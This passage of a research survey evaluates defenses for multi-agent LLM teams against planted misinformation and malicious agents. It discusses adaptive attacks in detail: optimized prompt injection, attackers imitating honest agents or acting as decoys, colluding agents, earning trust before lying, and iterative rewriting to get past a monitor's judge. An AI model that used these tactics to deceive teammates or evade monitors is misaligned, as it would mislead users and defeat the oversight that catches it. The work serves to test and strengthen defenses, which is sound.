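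As the first section showed, a larger model isn't necessarily safer. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, moving from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3-235B-A22B raised or lowered the undefended ASR depending on the attack, and INFA-GUARD's gain changed with it:

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defense → INFA-GUARD | Qwen3-235B-A22B, no defense → INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 23.3% | 79.3% → 13.4% |
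| Tool | 67.5% → 2.1% | 14.3% → 3.7% |

INFA-GUARD gained 36 points on GPT-4o-mini and 66 on Qwen3 under prompt attacks, but 65 and 11 under tool attacks. The Qwen3 agents mostly ignored harmful instructions in tool results but accepted their teammates' claims more readily. The gains under either attack could change again with a newer model, so those measured on GPT-4o-mini don't reliably predict the gains in a system built today.

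The severity of an attack also depends on which model writes the false claims, even when the questions are the same. Becker and colleagues had each of their three models write a false passage for every question, then tested every model on all the passages. Passages by Llama-3.3 lowered a single agent's accuracy by 24 points on average, while those by GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS each lowered it by 37. Llama-3.3's passages were the least harmful to all three models, including Llama-3.3 itself. GPT-4o generated the false arguments in the dataset of Li and colleagues, so a defense tested against arguments from a later model may face a harder task, even if the dataset has the same name.

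Sharing a dataset removes some of these differences, because anyone who tests a new defense on it can plant the same falsehoods. Li and colleagues have published their 108 tasks as MISINFOTASK, with the false arguments, the corresponding facts and a set number of agents for each task. Becker and colleagues have published their passages as MINT, with a note on whether two language models judged each passage to support a wrong answer.

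Two papers can use the same dataset and still test different teams or passages. In MISINFOTASK, a planning agent decides which agents can talk to each other, so a different planner produces different teams from the same task. On MINT's commonsense and moral questions, the passages that both judging models accepted lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the other passages did. One paper could use all the passages and another only the accepted ones, and both would correctly report that they had used MINT.

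The mix of tasks also affects the average. With GPT-4o-mini agents, ARGUS lowered toxicity on MISINFOTASK's argument and logic tasks from 3.98 to 1.63, or 59%. On its conceptual tasks, toxicity fell only from 5.58 to 4.42, or 21%. The dataset has twice as many conceptual tasks as logic tasks, and reversing the proportions would make ARGUS look considerably better. CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K specify even less of the test. They supply only questions and answers, so each research team has to add its own attackers, false arguments and communication channels for the defenses to deal with.

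## Do the gains hold against an attacker who knows the defense?

Most of the gains reported for these defenses come from fixed attacks, in which the malicious agents argue the same way whether or not a defense is running. An adaptive attacker would look for a version of the attack that the defense misses. Two quantities describe what such an attacker can achieve:

Protection against an attack = ASR without the defense − ASR with the defense, both under that attack

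Worst-case ASR = highest ASR with the defense, over all attacks available to the attacker

A test with a fixed attack measures protection against just that attack. An attacker who knows the defense can use the same attack or may find a better one, so the test gives only a lower limit on the worst-case damage.

### What can the attacker know?

An attacker who knows nothing about the defense has to use a fixed attack, while one who knows the type of defense can guess where it is weak. In the ring from the first section, an attacker who expects a fact-checker can have E argue about a subject language models know little about. An attacker who expects a detector of unusual agents can have E write like its neighbors. An attacker with the full design also knows the prompts, the thresholds and the training method, and can practice on a private copy. The most dangerous attacker can repeatedly see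 the real system's verdicts and revise each message accordingly.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker knows the full design. The code for BlindGuard, STAR and ShadowMem is public, and Luo and colleagues print the instructions for STAR's verifier and the threshold for suspicion. But an operator can change the threshold or train a detector on private conversations, so an attacker's copy may not match the deployed system exactly.

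How hard the attacker searches matters as well, even without any knowledge of the defense. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared ShadowMem with other defenses on single agents that read text planted by an attacker. This is only indirect evidence about teams. A simple attack added a standard malicious instruction to the text. A stronger one, PI2, used a language model to optimize its instructions for the task at hand and planted them at several points. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal with GPT-4o-mini agents:

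| Defense | Simple attack | PI2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 98.2% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 14.3% | 98.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 7.1% | 71.4% |
| PI-Detector, a trained classifier | 0.0% | 35.7% |
| ShadowMem | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PI-Detector and ShadowMem perform equally well against the simple attack, but PI2 gets past PI-Detector in more than a third of cases, even though it wasn't designed against either defense. PI-Detector's ASR is higher under PI2 than under the simple attack, but it also prevents more harm compared with no defense, 62 points rather than 14.

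Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each attempt gets past the defense with probability q, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a defense stops 95% of attempts, an attacker has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. An attacker who learns from each rejection should need fewer attempts. An operator who investigates the first rejection may stop the attacker early, but not if the attacker is practicing on a private copy of the defense.

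### Attackers that imitate honest agents

*BlindGuard* includes one of the few adaptive tests of a multi-agent defense. Its detector looks for agents whose replies are unlike the rest of the team's, so the malicious agents tried to make their case for the wrong answer read like an honest agent's reasoning. The attacker therefore used the principle of the defense, but didn't search for messages that the detector would miss. These are the ASRs after three rounds, for GPT-4o-mini agents on CommonsenseQA:

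| Topology | Ordinary attack, no defense | Ordinary attack, BlindGuard | Adaptive attack, no defense | Adaptive attack, BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.3% | 23.7% | not given | 21.4% |
| Tree | 33.0% | 24.0% | not given | 27.7% |
| Star | 50.3% | 22.0% | not given | 20.7% |
| Random | 42.0% | 30.0% | not given | 21.3% |

*BlindGuard* presents the last column as evidence of robustness. But in three of the four topologies, the adaptive attack did less damage than the ordinary one, so an attacker would do better to use the ordinary attack there. Adapting helped only in the tree, by 3.7 points, which is about 11 of 300 answers and could be chance.

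We can't tell how much BlindGuard reduced the adaptive attack's success, because the published figures don't include that attack's ASR against undefended teams. With BlindGuard, the ASR averaged 22.8% over the four topologies. If the adaptive attack would have misled 42% of agents in undefended teams, as the ordinary attack did, BlindGuard lowered the ASR by about 19 percentage points. If it would have misled only 25%, BlindGuard lowered the ASR by about two points.

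The AUC is more informative here because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is. It averaged 0.79 under both attacks, falling by two or three points in the chain and the star and rising by one to three in the other two topologies, so the imitation evidently failed to hide the attackers. The detector therefore presumably silenced about as many attackers as before, yet fewer honest agents ended up wrong. The most likely explanation is that the imitation made the attackers' arguments less convincing, which would also have lowered the missing undefended rate.

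Attackers may well be able to imitate normal messages better than in the published test, which used only one strategy. Even under the ordinary attack, some malicious agents escaped detection by staying on topic and adding plausible caveats. An attacker with a private copy of BlindGuard could collect such successes and build on them. *BlindGuard* acknowledges that its detector may fail against messages written to stay close to normal ones, and leaves this to future work.

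### Attackers that help one another

*BlindGuard* also tests a form of collusion in which one malicious agent deliberately draws the detector's attention while its allies argue more subtly. This time the undefended teams faced the same attack. Averaged over chains, stars and random graphs, the ASRs after three rounds were:

| Defense | Ordinary attack | Attack with a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 32.8% |
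| G-Safeguard | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| BlindGuard | 25.2% | 18.1% |

Even without a defense, the decoy attack was weaker than the ordinary one in every topology. In the tree, for example, its ASR was 27.5%, compared with 33.0% for the ordinary attack. The attackers probably lost much of their persuasive power because one of them was occupied with drawing attention to itself.

BlindGuard lowered the ASR by 14.7 points under the decoy attack and by 19.7 under the ordinary one, about 45% of the undefended rate in both cases. So the protection held, at least against the decoy attack. *BlindGuard* also claims that its detector was more robust than G-Safeguard, with a lower ASR "across rounds". After three rounds its ASR was 0.7 to 2.7 points lower in these topologies, but G-Safeguard's was slightly lower after round 1 in the random graph and after round 2 in the chain. G-Safeguard's final ASR hardly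 differed between the two attacks, and by round 3 both detectors may have been close to the lowest ASR that cutting channels can achieve.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the attackers adapted to each other but not to the defense. Endorsing or improving on each other's arguments lowered the undefended teams' share of correct votes by 11.6 points for GPT-5-Nano, but by only 3.3 for Qwen-Plus and 1.2 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo teams already lost most votes to independent attackers, so cooperation could add little.

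Luo and colleagues also ran the attack from *GroupGuard*, a 2026 paper by Tao and colleagues on colluding agents that coordinate through strategies borrowed from sociology. Undefended teams were right on 33.3% of questions under this attack, compared with 35.7% under independent attackers and 30.3% under cooperating ones. When STAR corrected false sentences in larger teams of seven agents, three of them malicious, the teams were right on 68.8% to 69.7% of questions across the three attacks. Luo and colleagues give no undefended rates for these larger teams, so how much STAR improved their accuracy is unknown.

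Cooperation affected the defenses differently. Of the five that Luo and colleagues tested, only BlindGuard gained less over the undefended teams when the attackers cooperated:

| Gain in correct votes, GPT-5-Nano | Independent attackers | Cooperating attackers |
|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | 20.0 points | 11.5 points |
| G-Safeguard | 22.2 points | 37.9 points |
| STAR | 32.8 points | 42.3 points |

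On this model, two attackers that endorsed each other's arguments cut BlindGuard's gain almost in half without knowing it was there. This makes sense because BlindGuard looks for unusual agents. The two attackers resemble each other, and once they have persuaded a third agent, the two remaining honest agents are the unusual ones. G-Safeguard learned from labeled attacks and may recognize mutual endorsement as suspicious.

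STAR's steady results don't show that it would withstand an attacker who knows about it. Its verifier judges each agent's sentences separately, so coordination among attackers makes little difference. An informed attacker would more likely target the verifier. In the heavy metal band example, the verifier rejected the attacker's conclusion with a confidence of 0.40, only slightly above the threshold of 0.3, so a somewhat more plausible sentence might have passed.

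### Weak points that fixed attacks leave untested

The main tests of ARGUS, INFA-GUARD and the credibility scores used fixed attacks. An informed attacker could try to exploit a feature of each design.

ARGUS's corrective agent has to read the attacker's messages to correct them, which gives the attacker a chance to persuade it. The agent may be as easy to mislead as the language-model graders that Li, Xu and colleagues tested. If an attacker looked the most trustworthy to INFA-GUARD, the defense would replace the agents it flagged with copies of the attacker, multiplying the attacker's votes.

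An agent can exploit credibility scores by earning trust before it lies. In the main experiments of Ebrahimi and colleagues, each agent was either honest or an adversary throughout, so the results don't measure this attack. The update rule allows an estimate of how their scheme would treat an agent whose honesty changed over time.

In a team of two honest agents and three that always lie, the honest pair needed about 20 questions to win the vote if the liars' scores fell 2% relative to theirs on each question. Suppose the adversaries first answer 50 questions honestly, and so well that their scores rise 1% relative to the honest pair's each time. Their relative scores are then 64% higher, and the honest pair needs about 45 questions to outvote them once they start lying. The adversaries could also lie on only one question in ten. At the same invented rates, they would gain about 7% over every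 ten questions and never lose control of the vote, so they could save their lies for the questions that matter.

Discounting old results faster would reduce the 45 questions, but an honest agent's score would also fall more after bad luck. It would help little against an adversary that rarely lies, because its record is that of a reliable agent.

### How much does each level of knowledge add?

No multi-agent study raises the attacker's knowledge step by step, but Wang, Jiang and colleagues did this for ShadowMem. It protects a single agent, so the results are again indirect. Here the attacker is the agent's own user, who tries to get a harmful action past ShadowMem's notes and judge. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

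| What the attacker knew and targeted | Notes and judge, untrained | Trained judge without notes | Notes and judge, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defense | 0.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Full design, targeting the notes | 25.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Full design, targeting the judge | 12.5% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Full design, targeting both | 37.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

The untrained version had stopped every fixed attack by rejecting every action, including harmless ones, so that result did not measure how easily an attacker could sway its judge. Against an attacker who knew the defense, it was the weakest of the three. It recorded the attacker's claims of authorization as facts in its notes, and its judge then approved actions it would otherwise have rejected.

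In these tests, the attacker could see whether each action went ahead. Wang, Jiang and colleagues then let the attacker read the judge's reasons for each rejection, and in some tests the notes too. The success rate stayed at 12.5% with the original search method, which used a fairly small language model. When a much stronger attacker, the coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5, did the rewriting with the same number of attempts, the rate rose to 16.7% with the reasons and 25.0% with both the reasons and the notes. The weaker attacker gained little from the feedback, so a test that gives such an attacker full access can look more demanding than it is.

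All the percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth, so there were probably 24 attacks. If so, the strongest attacker succeeded in six cases instead of two, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 47%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues give no undefended rate for the adaptive attacks, but this matters less than it does for BlindGuard, because if more attacks succeed against the defended system, the attacker has clearly gained, whatever the undefended rate. The undefended rate is essential when ASR stays the same or falls, because the attack itself may then have become weaker.

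The trained version of ShadowMem, however, stopped every attack when the user was honest and the attacker could only plant text in the agent's surroundings, even if Codex could read the reasons and the notes. The same design-aware attacks, without that feedback, succeeded in up to 23.2% of cases against the trained judge without notes, so they weren't harmless. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 56 test cases. With no successes in 56, the true success rate could still be about 5%.

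The difference between 25% and zero depends on whether the defense can check instructions against something the attacker can't alter. With an honest user, the notes contain a reliable record of what the user wanted, so an instruction to do something else stands out however the attacker words it. When the attacker is the user, that record comes from the attacker. In the successful attacks, the attacker gave innocent explanations that nothing in the conversation contradicted, for example that a confidential file was an outdated copy and could be deleted.

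Misinformation in a team resembles the second case more than the first, even though the user is honest. A defense can use the user's question about planets to check that the agents are discussing the length of a day, but not to check how long Saturn's day is. E stays on topic and appears to help, so the defense needs reliable knowledge from elsewhere to reject E's measurement, such as a model's training, a trustworthy source or the agents' records. ShadowMem's zero therefore gives little reason for optimism about multi-agent defenses.

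### Is it enough to stop simple attacks?

A defense that an expert can evade may still be worth running, because much misinformation has no attacker behind it. The honest agents that Becker and colleagues misinformed with false passages weren't trying to evade a defense, and an outdated web page doesn't change when a defense rejects it. A test with fixed false claims is appropriate for such errors.

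Evasion can also weaken an attack. In the topologies averaged above, the decoy attack misled 33% of agents in undefended teams, compared with 45% for the ordinary attack. So even if the decoy attack had evaded BlindGuard completely, an attacker who felt they had to use it would have done 12 percentage points less damage than the ordinary attack did to undefended teams.

The benefit shrinks as more attackers adapt. Assuming ARGUS lowers accuracy on clean tasks by 1 point, it breaks even when 12% of tasks are attacked. If half of the attacks evaded ARGUS entirely, its average gain would drop from 7.2 to 3.6 points, and it would break even when 22% of tasks were attacked.

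That half wouldn't stay constant either. Once somebody publishes a way around a defense, unsophisticated attackers can use it too. Attackers also have more reason to work at getting around a defense where a wrong answer is worth a lot, such as in a system that approves payments. And an operator who trusts the defense may give the agents more authority, so that a successful attack does more damage than it would have without the defense. Stopping simple attacks is useful, but its value depends on the operator knowing that the defense has been shown to stop only those.

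### What would a convincing test contain?

A test of whether the gains hold would first run the adaptive attack on undefended teams. For BlindGuard, this would mean repeating the same questions with the detector switched off, which would take little effort compared with developing the attack.

The attacker should also know the defense's full design and try to cause wrong final answers while the defense is running. Avoiding suspicion is a poor substitute for that goal, because a malicious agent can do it by saying nothing harmful. BlindGuard's imitators seem to have made themselves less persuasive for the sake of a disguise that didn't work. An attacker that kept whichever strategy produced the most wrong answers would have dropped that one.

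A study should state the search budget, which covers the number of attempts, the model that writes them and the feedback that model receives. Results at several budgets would show whether the attack's success rate has leveled off or is still rising. Developing the attack on one set of questions and testing it on another would also show whether it is a general way around the defense. An attack that needs 50 attempts for each question may be too slow to use against a live system.

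Finally, the test should report clean accuracy at the same threshold. An operator can catch more imitators by lowering the threshold for flagging agents, but this also flags more honest agents. Even a detector with a high AUC can face a steep tradeoff. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), one detector had an AUC of 0.94 on LLaMA3-8B but caught only 46% of unsafe inputs at the threshold that flagged 5% of safe ones. This evidence is also indirect, because the detectors learn only from safe examples and look for unusual activity inside a single language model.

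When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the training data, the AUC fell to 0.71. A clean test made up only of familiar questions would not show this drop. Adjusting the scores with small labeled samples of unsafe text and unfamiliar harmless text raised the AUC to 0.98, but an operator facing a new attack may not have such samples.

The existing tests meet these requirements only in part:

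| Test | Undefended rate for the same attack | Attacker's knowledge of the defense | Search against the defense | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard, imitation | No | Its principle | None, one strategy | Yes, on easy questions |
| BlindGuard, decoy | Yes | Its principle | None, one strategy | Yes, on easy questions |
| STAR, cooperating attackers | Yes, for teams of five | None | None | No |
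| ShadowMem, single agent | No | Full design, then reasons and notes | Repeated rewriting, with a weak and a strong attacker | Yes, on about 18 tasks |

Only the test on a single agent included a real search for attacks that beat the defense. Its method would work on teams with little change. Codex, or a similar agent, could rewrite E's messages after each failed attempt to win the vote. It would first have only the detector's design, then the detector's suspicion scores as well. A second set of teams would face the same messages without a detector.
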